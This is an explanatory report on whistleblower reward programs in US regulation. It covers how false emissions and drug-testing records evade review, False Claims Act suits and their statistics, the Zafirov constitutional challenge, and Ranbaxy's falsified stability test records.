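# Whistleblower reward programs as detectors of false regulatory records

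## Why false records go unseen and what a reward buys

Whistleblower reward programs pay people for information about wrongdoing, usually with a share of the money the government then collects. The United States has several. The False Claims Act, which Congress amended heavily in 1986, lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the recovery. Rewards came later to tax and securities enforcement. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, dates the change to 2006, when Congress made awards to tax informants mandatory, and to 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act created a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US financial markets. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a similar office for artificial intelligence.

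Many of the rules that whistleblower reward programs might help enforce depend on records that the regulated company produces itself. A carmaker measures its own exhaust, and a drug manufacturer tests its own batches. A false regulatory record is a log, test result, account or report that a regulator relies on and that its keeper knows to be untrue or incomplete. This definition excludes honest mistakes, which matters in practice because employees can often tell whether anyone knew a number was wrong, while an outsider who finds the error often can't.

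### How a false record passes review

Vehicle emissions are an example of this difficulty. A manufacturer may sell a group of vehicles in the United States only after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate for that group. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2018) describes the procedure. The manufacturer runs the required emissions tests and sends the results to the EPA with its application. The EPA reviews the application and selects some vehicles, partly by targeting and partly at random, for confirmatory tests at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It then grants or refuses the certificate. For vehicles it does not select, the EPA has only the manufacturer's figures when it decides.

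A reviewer with such a file can check that nothing is missing, that the numbers fall under the limits and that they agree with one another, but a competent forger will have made sure of all this. The evidence of forgery tends to be in data the file leaves out, such as the instrument's raw output or the runs that failed. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on records kept under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), illustrates the need for such data with the number 23, which means nothing without a unit. Tracing the number back to a real measurement may also require the time of the test, the identity of the analyst and the instrument, and the audit trail, a computer-generated log of every creation, change and deletion. FDA inspectors are allowed to see and copy all of this, including emails. But they still have to choose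 which of a factory's records to open, and they can't recover a result that somebody wrote on loose paper and threw away.

It is hard to know how common false records are without a second, honest measurement of the same thing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made one in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state pollution board. The researchers left 240 plants under that system and sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure again. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the second measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors had also reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19 percent were.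 Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do in full, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the tests.

These rates come from auditors in one state who depended on the plants for their fees, so they do not apply to American drug or car makers. But in those industries too, a single reading just under the limit looks ordinary. The cluster of readings just under the limit became visible only when many plants were examined together.

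The experiment also found a remedy that required no informants. In another 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had a fifth of their readings checked, adding a bonus for accuracy in the second year. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. A regulator that can cheaply repeat a measurement may therefore have little need to pay for tips. The case for rewards is stronger when a second measurement is expensive, when the event is over and cannot be repeated, or when the company has prepared for the check.

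### Three forms of false record

*Invented data* are results reported without a test or changed after one. Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary that makes trucks and diesel engines, sought certificates for more than 50 engine families between 2010 and 2019. According to EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*, the company regularly altered test data, ran tests improperly or made up figures without running the test. Any honest repeat of the test can expose invented data, because the reported number has no connection with the engine. EPA caught Hino through its own confirmatory testing, but by then the false applications covered ten model years.

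*Omitted data* are harder to find. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of a drug, gets a failing result, tests other samples until one passes and files only the pass. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. Every number in the file is a genuine reading, but the file is false because it leaves out the failures. A marginal batch may well pass again if an inspector has it retested. The FDA therefore requires manufacturers to keep failing and suspect results. Even when a company has good scientific grounds to set a result aside, it must keep that result in the batch record with the reasons. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists problems the FDA has cited in warning letters since 2014: discarded results, unreported failing results, "unofficial" tests of samples, and audit trails that companies had disabled at the time of the inspection. The FDA has also cited invented batch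 records for work that nobody had performed.

The remaining form is a *true record of a staged test*. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the EPA's published driving cycles. During a test the cars ran in a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides; on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The test results were accurate, and the EPA would have got much the same figures by repeating the standard test in its own laboratory. The agency told the EPA Office of Inspector General that it missed the scheme because diesels made up a very small part of the light vehicle fleet and did not seem to merit special attention, because Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the rules required, and because the EPA relied on the standard cycles and had no control that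 could detect a device built around them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a 2014 study by measuring emissions on the road. The EPA has since added its own road measurements and unannounced variations of the test cycles.

Real cases mix these forms. Volkswagen's staged tests depended on an omission, since the company had not disclosed the software. Hino also left software functions out of its applications.

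Each form of falsification requires work by someone inside the organization. Volkswagen's engineers began designing the engine in 2006, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes a meeting at which participants disagreed over the direction of the project. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining them. They explained the software to two senior managers, who are alleged in the indictment to have encouraged further concealment. The company agreed to plead guilty, while the charges against individuals were still accusations at that stage. People in engine development and quality management therefore knew about the deception for years before an outside study alerted the EPA.

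Some evidence suggests that employees are a productive source of tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees. However, most of these were frauds against the employer, where reporting a colleague helps the company. Reporting a false emissions file means accusing the company, so employees could be much less likely to do it. Beri and Baker studied cases closer to this kind. At least 90 percent of the 30 well-known whistleblowers in their sample were insiders, but they drew the sample from lists of people who had spoken up, so it cannot show how many others knew and kept quiet.

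### Two program designs

De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, states that paying whistleblowers is economically attractive because it is cheaper to draw out information that witnesses already hold than to produce it through an investigation. American law rewards whistleblowers in two ways, which differ most in who controls the case.

Under the False Claims Act, the informant, called the relator, files a lawsuit in the government's name, known as a qui tam suit. The government investigates and decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit. If it declines, the relator may go on alone, so an agency's lack of interest does not by itself end the case. Congress intended this independence, and a statement in the Congressional Record (1999) gives three aims for the 1986 amendments: to encourage people who know of fraud to come forward, to force the government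 to investigate and act on credible allegations, and to add the resources of relators and their lawyers to the government's own. However, the Act's purpose, in the words of the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 111-97*, is to combat "fraud against the United States", so a false record that cost the government no money is difficult to bring under it.

In a tip-and-award program, the informant sends information to an agency, which alone decides whether to open a case and, if money comes in, whether the information earned an award. The tax and SEC programs work this way. These programs can cover a much wider range of subjects, since the government need not have lost anything, and sending a tip costs the informant far less than a lawsuit. But a true report can still fail. Givati mentions that the information may not convince the agency, or the agency may have too many cases.

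Both designs normally pay a percentage of the money collected, 15 to 30 percent in the tax program and 10 to 30 percent in the SEC's. To set a fixed sum, which would be simpler, a legislature would have to guess how large the frauds will be. A share grows with the case, so it offers most for information about the largest violations. It also limits the government's risk, since a worthless tip earns no reward and takes only the time needed to read it. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that false reports are rare because nobody earns anything from a tip that does not hold up. That is a fair point about the payments, but it leaves out the work of sorting the tips. Beri and Baker add, from economic theory, that if the reward exceeded the sanction, the informant and the wrongdoer could arrange a violation together, pay the penalty and split the surplus. A share below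 100 percent can never exceed the penalty, but a fixed sum could if the penalty were small.

Givati shows that a violation with a low sanction relative to the violator's gain calls for a larger reward, because only a high chance of exposure will deter it. A fixed percentage pays less in that case. This matters for false records because regulators often respond to them with something other than a fine, such as withdrawing a licence, ordering a recall or demanding new tests. The reward then depends heavily on the award base, the part of the sanction from which the program calculates the informant's share. Hino agreed to a civil penalty of $525 million, a criminal fine of $521.76 million, and a recall and mitigation projects worth almost $300 million. A hypothetical informant with a 20 percent share would receive $105 million if only the civil penalty counted and about $209 million if the fine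 counted too. The recall and the projects would add nothing, since no money from them reaches the government.

### The informant's decision

An employee who knows of a false record and thinks only of money should report it if

p × s × S ÷ (1 + r)^T > C

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction that the company pays and the informant shares in, s is the award share, and S is the award base. T is the number of years until payment, r is the yearly rate at which the informant discounts later payment, and C is the personal cost of reporting. For the outcome measured by p to occur, the agency has to take up the case (or, in a qui tam suit, the relator has to pursue it), somebody has to prove the violation, the company has to pay, and the informant has to meet the program's conditions.

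In a hypothetical case, an engineer can document a fraud that would bring a sanction of $50 million. With an award share of 20 percent, a successful report pays $10 million. If the chance of success is one in ten, the report is worth $1 million on average, or about $0.71 million if payment takes seven years and the engineer discounts at 5 percent. Someone close to retirement might accept the risk. For someone with twenty well-paid years ahead in a small industry, $0.71 million may not cover the lost income. Most people would also value a one-in-ten chance of $10 million at less than $1 million, because nine times out of ten they would get nothing.

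The formula uses the same C whether the report succeeds or fails, which probably understates the cost of failure. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a formal model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service in which every reporter bears the cost of reporting, but those whose claims are upheld also gain a benefit and those whose claims are rejected are also punished. Suppose that reporting costs the engineer $300,000 and that a failed report costs another $500,000 in lost prospects. The expected cost is then $300,000 plus nine-tenths of $500,000, or $750,000, and the engineer stays silent. In the same model, colleagues who support a reporter also lose if the claim fails, so they have a reason to hold back, and without their corroboration p is likely to be even lower.

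Money is only part of the decision to report. In at least 87 percent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower appeared to act partly on moral grounds, and a strong enough conviction can lead someone to report even when the sum is negative. Fear of retaliation discourages reporting, with some reason, since employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. This group may be especially important for false records, because the person who can best prove that a test never took place is often the one who signed for it. In that person's case, C includes the risk of prosecution.

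## Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act in the drug industry

Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs for older and poorer patients, pay for a large part of the drugs that Americans take. Fraud by a drug company therefore often leads to false claims for public money, and an employee who knows of it can file a qui tam suit. The Justice Department has counted these suits since the 1986 amendments. Its figures and the histories of individual cases give rough values for most of the terms in the employee's decision: the chance of success, the award share, the award base and the years of waiting.

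### From sealed complaint to award

The relator files the complaint in federal court under seal, so the public and the defendant can't read it, and serves it only on the government. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to intervene. Judges may extend this period for good cause, as Willett explained for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (2026). The wait can last years. Ronald Streck sued the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2014, and the government took until 2018 to decline to intervene, according to *WMHW Secures Victory; U.S. Supreme Court Denies Eli Lilly's Petition for Certiorari* (2026), a statement by his lawyers, Walden Macht Haran & Williams.

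The government keeps considerable control over a suit it has declined to take over. It can intervene later for good cause and then ask the court to dismiss it over the relator's objection. Judges must grant that request in "all but the most exceptional cases", a Supreme Court standard that Branch (2026) restated for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*.

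A suit that survives ends in a settlement or a trial. A defendant that loses at trial pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In drug cases the penalties can be much larger than the damages, because every prescription a public program paid for can count as a claim. Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio sued Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, in 2012 over its promotion of two HIV drugs, Prezista and Intelence. ArentFox Schiff's *Patel Quoted on Qui Tam Appeal in Third Circuit* reports that the jury found the company responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims. The jury put the federal loss at $120 million. The judge tripled this to $360 million and added $8,000 per claim, or about $1.28 billion, for a total of $1.64 billion. Janssen's appeal brief (2025) calls this the largest judgment in the Act's history.

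Penalties on this scale may not survive an appeal. Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions* describes another case in which penalties made up $352 million of a $487 million judgment. The court found that the judgment violated the constitutional ban on excessive fines and cut it to $217 million. Janssen is also challenging its penalties.

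The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervenes and 25 to 30 percent if it does not (National Law Review, *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act*, 2025). A successful relator also recovers reasonable expenses and lawyers' fees. The higher range compensates relators for funding the litigation and bearing its risk. If the Janssen judgment stood in full and the company paid it, the two relators would share $410 million to $492 million.

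The *first-to-file bar* is one of two rules that limit who can claim an award. While a suit is pending, only the government may bring a related one based on the same facts. A colleague with better documents may therefore have no claim, and may not know about the earlier suit because the complaint is under seal. Branch points out that a suit dismissed on procedural grounds does not block a later one that raises the same claims.

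Under the *public-disclosure bar*, a court must dismiss a suit that rests on allegations already public through certain channels, such as news reports, federal hearings or federal audits, unless the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an "original source". That is broadly someone who told the government before the disclosure or who has independent knowledge that adds materially to it. An employee with raw test results may well qualify, but an outsider who noticed from published figures that the results looked implausible would have a harder time.

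Both rules encourage people to report early and to report something new. They do less to encourage corroboration, which matters in cases about false records because the company can usually produce a complete file that contradicts the relator. A second witness can still testify, but normally receives no share of the recovery.

### From a false record to a claim for money

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly makes or uses "a false record or statement material to a false or fraudulent claim". It also covers companies that knowingly avoid paying money they owe to the government. A false record does not violate the Act merely because a regulator relied on it, so the whistleblower has to prove the falsehood and connect it to a payment.

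In Streck's suit against Lilly, the alleged false price reports were directly linked to the government's loss. Drug makers owe Medicaid a rebate that depends on the average prices they report to the government. Lilly raised some prices retroactively and, according to the suit, failed to pay rebates on the increases. If the reported price is too low, the rebate is too low, and anyone with the correct price can calculate the difference. Even so, the case took twelve years. A jury found Lilly liable in 2022, an appeals court affirmed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in May 2026, leaving a judgment of more than $220 million with interest. A 25 percent share for the whistleblower would be $55 million. Discounted at 5 percent a year, $55 million received after twelve years is worth about $31 million on the day of filing.

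Trial data are less directly tied to government payments. Ventavia, which ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial under contract, hired Brook Jackson in September 2020 to oversee testing sites. During her about two weeks there, she reported what she saw as breaches of the trial protocol to her supervisors. She then reported them to the FDA and lost her job the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer had sent the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious adverse events. To bring a claim under the False Claims Act, she also had to argue that the FDA would otherwise have refused emergency authorization, and that the government's payments for the vaccine were therefore obtained by fraud.

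No court trial tested these allegations. The government initially declined to intervene, then intervened to end the suit. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies with demands for evidence. In an opinion by Willett, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026, along with the dismissal of her retaliation claim. The trial court had rejected the retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in activity the Act protects or that Ventavia knew of it. Her case is not evidence that the clinical trial data were false. It does show that the government may oppose a relator who alleges false data, particularly when its own regulator has already defended the product.

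Even when a whistleblower can connect a false record to a government payment, the falsehood must also be material, a requirement that has been a serious obstacle in vaccine and drug cases.

### The record year and what it contains

Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the highest annual total so far. According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, more than $5.7 billion of this related to health care. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits that year, while the government opened 401 investigations of its own. In 1987, the first year in the department's statistics, whistleblowers filed 31 qui tam suits and the government opened 340 matters.

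The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* lists $5.34 billion for qui tam cases in fiscal 2025, or 77.5 percent of the total. The table below splits that amount by whether the government intervened and compares it with all earlier years since the 1986 amendments. The percentages are calculated from the department's amounts.

| Qui tam cases | Recoveries, 2025 | Relator awards, 2025 | Awards as share, 2025 | Recoveries, 1987–2024 | Awards as share, 1987–2024 |
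|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government intervened or otherwise pursued | $3.05 billion | $286 million | 9.4% | $50.1 billion | 16.6% |
| Government declined | $2.29 billion | $44 million | 1.9% | $5.6 billion | 23.7% |
| Total | $5.34 billion | $330 million | 6.2% | $55.6 billion | 17.3% |

Relators' 1.9 percent share in declined cases is below the legal minimum of 25 percent mostly because of timing. The department counts a judgment when a court enters it but pays relators only from money it has collected. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* also suggests that awards for some of the year's cases are still to come. The Janssen verdict accounts for about $1.64 billion of the $2.29 billion in declined cases. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which campaigns for these suits, acknowledges in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the government has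 not yet recovered any of that money.

The Janssen appeal is before the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court. Its judges heard oral argument and then referred the case to mediation, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, so they may never rule on it. The law firm Covington calculates that six cases made up nearly 60 percent of 2025 recoveries and that three judgments totaling more than $2.8 billion are under appeal. Without those three, the year's total would be about $4.1 billion, which is more than the $3.1 billion of 2024 but well below the previous high of $6.2 billion in 2014. Cases that the government declined to join brought in about 10 percent of qui tam recoveries before 2025 and 43 percent in 2025, or about 18 percent if Janssen is excluded.

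The growth in the number of suits need not mean that more insiders are reporting. The Justice Department has begun a separate initiative for "data miners", who look for signs of fraud in large sets of data. Only 458 of the 1,297 new suits concerned health care, and Covington notes that nearly two-thirds concerned neither health care nor defence.

The average outcome for a prospective relator is modest. Since 1986, relators have filed 10,487 suits over health programs and received $7.6 billion, or about $727,000 per suit filed. Some of these suits are still pending, and relators often divide the award among themselves and with their lawyers. The average is close to the $0.71 million that made reporting a doubtful choice for the hypothetical engineer. Covington reports 566 settlements and judgments in fiscal 2023, a year in which 1,218 new matters began. This crude ratio of 46 percent probably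 overstates relators' chance of success, since it includes the government's own cases and one suit can produce several settlements.

How much of this money the government would have recovered without relators is a separate question, which the statistics can't answer.

### What was false in the large drug cases

Many of the largest drug cases did not require a false regulatory record. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved, but companies may not promote it for that use, and public programs often do not cover it. *Off-label marketing* cases treat the resulting claims for payment as false. Examples include the Janssen verdict and Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement of 2009, which concerned the painkiller Bextra and several other drugs. The evidence in these cases is largely what sales staff told doctors.

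Kickback cases have even less to do with record-keeping. The doctor may have written an accurate prescription for a patient who needed the drug, but the claim is still legally false if an illegal payment influenced it. Drug manufacturers agreed to pay more than $660 million in fiscal 2025 over two such practices, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One was helping patients with their copayments, which leaves the patient with little to pay for an expensive drug while Medicare pays the rest. The other was paying doctors to speak at company events. The Anti-Fraud Coalition lists settlements of $425 million with Teva, the largest generic drug manufacturer, and $176 million with Gilead.

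Kickback suits can fail for lack of evidence. Arnold & Porter's *A Large Evidentiary Hole* (2026) describes a suit over free services that Janssen Biotech gave to medical practices. The suit had been in court for about ten years when the judge found that the relator could prove neither an unlawful payment nor a wilful violation.

Cases about *reported prices*, such as Lilly's, do involve false regulatory records, because the government uses the company's own figure to calculate what the company owes it. These cases also suit the Act well, because the error is itself an amount of money. The remaining cases are about *manufacturing or trial data*, the records for which a second measurement is often hardest to get.

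The best-known manufacturing case concerned a GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. In 2002 GSK sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to help correct problems the FDA had found there. She reported contamination and mixed-up tablets to her superiors, and GSK dismissed her in 2003. She filed a qui tam suit the following year. In 2010 GSK agreed to pay $750 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $600 million was a civil settlement. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22 percent of the federal government's roughly $436 million share of the civil settlement.

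Pfizer's marketing settlement was three times as large as the one in Eckard's case, but its relators together received only slightly more than she did. Of the $2.3 billion, $1.3 billion resolved criminal charges, and the relators received no share of it. The federal part of the civil settlement was about $669 million, of which six relators shared about $102 million. In both cases, the awards were based on an amount far smaller than the announced total. Eckard received more than any of Pfizer's relators partly because she did not have to share her award.

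However, the Cidra case is only partly a precedent for exposing false records. The government accused the factory of selling defective drugs, including a skin ointment contaminated with microbes and tablets that split apart. An independent test of the drugs could find these defects. Ranbaxy, a generic manufacturer that paid $500 million in 2013, is a clearer example because it falsified the tests. GSK's $3 billion settlement in 2012 also partly concerned omitted data, since the company pleaded guilty to withholding safety information about its diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA, but it covered off-label marketing and reported prices as well.

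Of the large settlements and judgments named here, one mainly concerned falsified test data and another partly did. Hontos, DeLong and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Set New Record, Exceeding $6.8 Billion*, review the main drug cases of fiscal 2025, the most recent year. They list off-label promotion, kickbacks, price-fixing, a consulting firm's advice to an opioid manufacturer, and a $948.8 million judgment against a pharmacy for dispensing drugs without valid prescriptions. None of these concerned manufacturing or trial data. The list covers only prominent cases, and smaller settlements may differ.

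There are several possible reasons. A marketing campaign needs hundreds of sales representatives, any of whom can become a relator, while only a few people may know that a laboratory threw away a failing result. Damages are also easier to establish when the whole claim was ineligible for payment than when patients received a drug that may have worked despite its false paperwork. Or companies may falsify data less often than they pay kickbacks. Recovery figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out fraud that nobody reported.

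### The constitutional dispute

A relator enforces federal law without holding a federal post, and defendants have long argued that the Constitution forbids this. The argument gained support in 2023, when Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in a Supreme Court dissent and two other justices said the Court should consider it in a suitable case. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida. Zafirov had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they sent Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments, and the government had declined to intervene.

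Mizelle relied on the Appointments Clause, which requires the President to appoint officers of the United States. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a continuing position established by law. Mizelle found that Zafirov met both conditions. Zafirov had chosen whom to sue, on which theories and with what evidence, and in the judge's view the "office of relator" continued to exist whether or not anyone filled it.

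The defendants also made two arguments that Mizelle did not decide. They argued that the President cannot supervise relators closely enough to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and that the Constitution vests executive power, including the power to sue on the nation's behalf, in the President alone. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, their lawyer called relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters" at oral argument.

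Zafirov and the Justice Department replied that a relator is a private party with a private interest in the award. Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads* reports their argument that relators can only file a sealed complaint on their own authority and have no government resources. Zafirov and the department also cited the qui tam laws that Congress passed in the early years of the republic. Mizelle had considered the historical examples and found them insufficient.

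In an opinion by Branch, the Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on September 1, 2026, on the single ground that relators do not occupy a continuing position. The court compared them with a surgeon who examined pension applicants as they appeared and a merchant who appraised imported goods in particular disputes. The Supreme Court had treated neither as an officer in the nineteenth century. A relator likewise acts in one case and receives at most one payment.

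The defendants' strongest precedent was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though the job was temporary and limited to a single task. Branch answered that an independent counsel drew public pay and that a successor could take over the work midway, as happened in *Morrison*. Nobody can succeed a relator who abandons a suit. If a relator dies, the estate can continue the claim, but only on the relator's behalf.

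This ruling ends the Appointments Clause argument in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026) notes that it agrees with every other appeals court that has considered the question. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the two remaining arguments back to Mizelle. Those arguments depend more on how much control the government has over a relator. The government's power to dismiss a suit, which the Fifth Circuit applied so readily to Jackson, is a good answer to them. But that power also weakens the independence that distinguishes a qui tam suit from a tip. If the department has to show that it controls relators to save the law, it has less reason to leave them alone when their allegations embarrass a regulator.

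A court could also strike down the qui tam provisions only for cases that the government has declined to join. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that Judge Cindy Chung asked at the argument in the Janssen appeal why the challengers had attacked the provisions as a whole and not only their use in declined cases. The narrower ruling would leave most of the money untouched, if the years before 2025 are a guide. But it would have ended the suits against Lilly and Janssen, and relators would have no way to continue a case after the Justice Department declined it.

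## Ranbaxy's falsified drug test records

On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of India's largest drug maker, Ranbaxy Laboratories, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA about its tests. The group agreed to pay $500 million. FDA inspectors visited one of Ranbaxy's factories both before and after an informant contacted the agency, so the case allows a rough comparison of inspections with and without inside information.

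### How the stability records were false

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States sends the FDA its own test data. Gary Buehler, who headed the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in 2009 that the system depends on honest applicants, and that otherwise "the whole house of cards will fall down" (quoted in *Dirty medicine*, Eban's 2013 investigation of Ranbaxy for *Fortune*). According to Eban, companies hurry because the first to challenge a brand-name patent successfully can sell its copy for six months without generic competitors, at up to 80 percent of the brand's price. Once other manufacturers enter, the price falls to about 5 percent.

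Stability tests measure how a drug's quality changes over time with temperature, humidity and light, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. They are hard to speed up because a laboratory keeps samples from a batch in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity and tests some of them at fixed intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The manufacturer uses the results to set the expiry date and storage instructions, and to look for impurities.

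At its factory in Paonta Sahib, in northern India, Ranbaxy took hundreds of samples out of the chambers and left them in refrigerators until someone tested them. The law firm Skadden's memorandum *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) gives the temperature as 4 degrees Celsius. The laboratory sometimes ran the tests months late, or did the 3-, 6- and 9-month tests for a batch on the same day. Ranbaxy told the FDA that the tests had taken place on schedule and did not mention the refrigerators.

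Suppose a laboratory is due to test a sample at three months but keeps it in a refrigerator and tests it at nine. Cold slows most chemical changes, so the sample has probably aged by some unknown amount between three and nine months. The measured value may be genuine, but with a false date it is a poor guide to shelf life. Because of the false dates, an FDA reviewer would have seen evenly spaced results.

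Most of the detail comes from Ranbaxy's own audit, which its lawyer sent to the FDA in July 2007. The agency listed the results in a letter to the company (FDA, 2009). On February 22, 2006, the refrigerators held 239 samples for US applications. Of these, 129 belonged to studies that were still running, and all 171 of their test reports gave wrong dates. In 122 places the reported value differed from the raw data. Nobody had kept clear records of how long samples had waited in the refrigerators, so the company had to estimate, and its estimates ranged from 2 to 201 days. The auditors found 2,257 errors in test dates in pending applications and 1,676 errors of various kinds in 15 approved applications.

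Copying mistakes probably explain some of these errors, but chance can hardly explain wrong dates in all 171 reports. The FDA also noted that Ranbaxy corrected the dates for two drugs in August 2006, then kept reporting false dates for them in its annual reports. At least one correction turned a passing result into a failure, because the corrected data showed an impurity in one batch above its limit.

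### Thakur's review and the company's response

Eban reconstructs the internal history from more than 1,000 confidential documents and interviews with over a dozen current and former employees. Ranbaxy declined to make anyone available to her. Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who had spent ten years at Bristol-Myers Squibb, joined Ranbaxy in June 2003 to manage its research information. On August 18, 2004, his boss, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check the company's data on every drug in every market. World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had just examined Vimta, a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients.

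Thakur's staff compared the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators. After ten days they had enough for Kumar to write a four-page report to the chief executive. Of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight. In late 2004 Kumar told five members of a board committee that the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries were partly fabricated. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing the regulators. The committee did not support him, and he resigned within two days. The trade publication Pink Sheet (2013) quotes an allegation from Thakur's later suit that the company asked Kumar to destroy the evidence.

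On November 9, 2004, Ranbaxy withdrew the seven AIDS drugs that Vimta had tested from the WHO's list of approved products and promised to retest them. According to Eban, Ranbaxy's executives decided to disclose nothing further. Thakur stayed at the company without Kumar's protection. Three months after the board meeting, internal auditors began a ten-week review of his department, and in late April 2005 the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. He replied that its computer staff had planted the evidence, and he resigned on April 24.

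On August 15, 2005, Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO, posing as a scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. Nobody answered, probably because the message was too vague to act on. An anonymous writer can't easily supply detail without giving himself away. Thakur then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official responsible for investigations replied and asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to keep his own part small, but he agreed.

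### Two inspections of the same factory

FDA inspectors visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004, only weeks after Kumar had briefed the board committee, and found nothing wrong.

In October 2005 the FDA's drug division asked for urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's factories. It advised the inspectors to collect documents on the day they requested them, because the informant had said the company fabricated papers overnight. But the agency gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as it normally did for foreign inspections. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers had moved into the factories and were producing records for the visit.

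The inspectors visited Paonta Sahib from February 20 to 25, 2006, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. They learned that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written company procedure allowed it. They also found chambers full of samples with no logbooks to identify them. FDAnews (2006) also reported that the factory had too few people to run the stability tests. The FDA sent a warning letter on June 15.

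The difference between the two visits is good evidence that Thakur's information helped, but other things had changed as well. In 2005 Ranbaxy decided to move production of its US drugs from another Indian factory, in Dewas, to Paonta Sahib, so there may have been more to find. Inspectors also search differently when they already suspect fraud, whatever made them suspicious.

The same information led to less at Dewas. The FDA inspected that factory in February and March 2006 and did not consider its problems significant at the time, according to the FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). Ranbaxy USA later acknowledged that inspectors had found incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability program there in 2006. The false test dates in its guilty plea were for drugs from Dewas. The FDA took strong action against the factory only after inspecting it again in early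 2008. Inspectors at Paonta Sahib that year found batch records with the signatures or initials of employees who were not at the site on the dates shown.

Testing the drugs would not have exposed most of the falsification. The FDA analysed many products from both factories in 2006, and officials said in 2008 that the samples had met their specifications. There was at least one exception, since the agency had found that batches of the acne drug isotretinoin, which Ranbaxy sold as Sotret, had lost potency before their expiry date (Pink Sheet, *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter*, 2006). But Ranbaxy's auditors found all 129 refrigerated samples from the active studies within specification, even though every report on them gave a wrong date.

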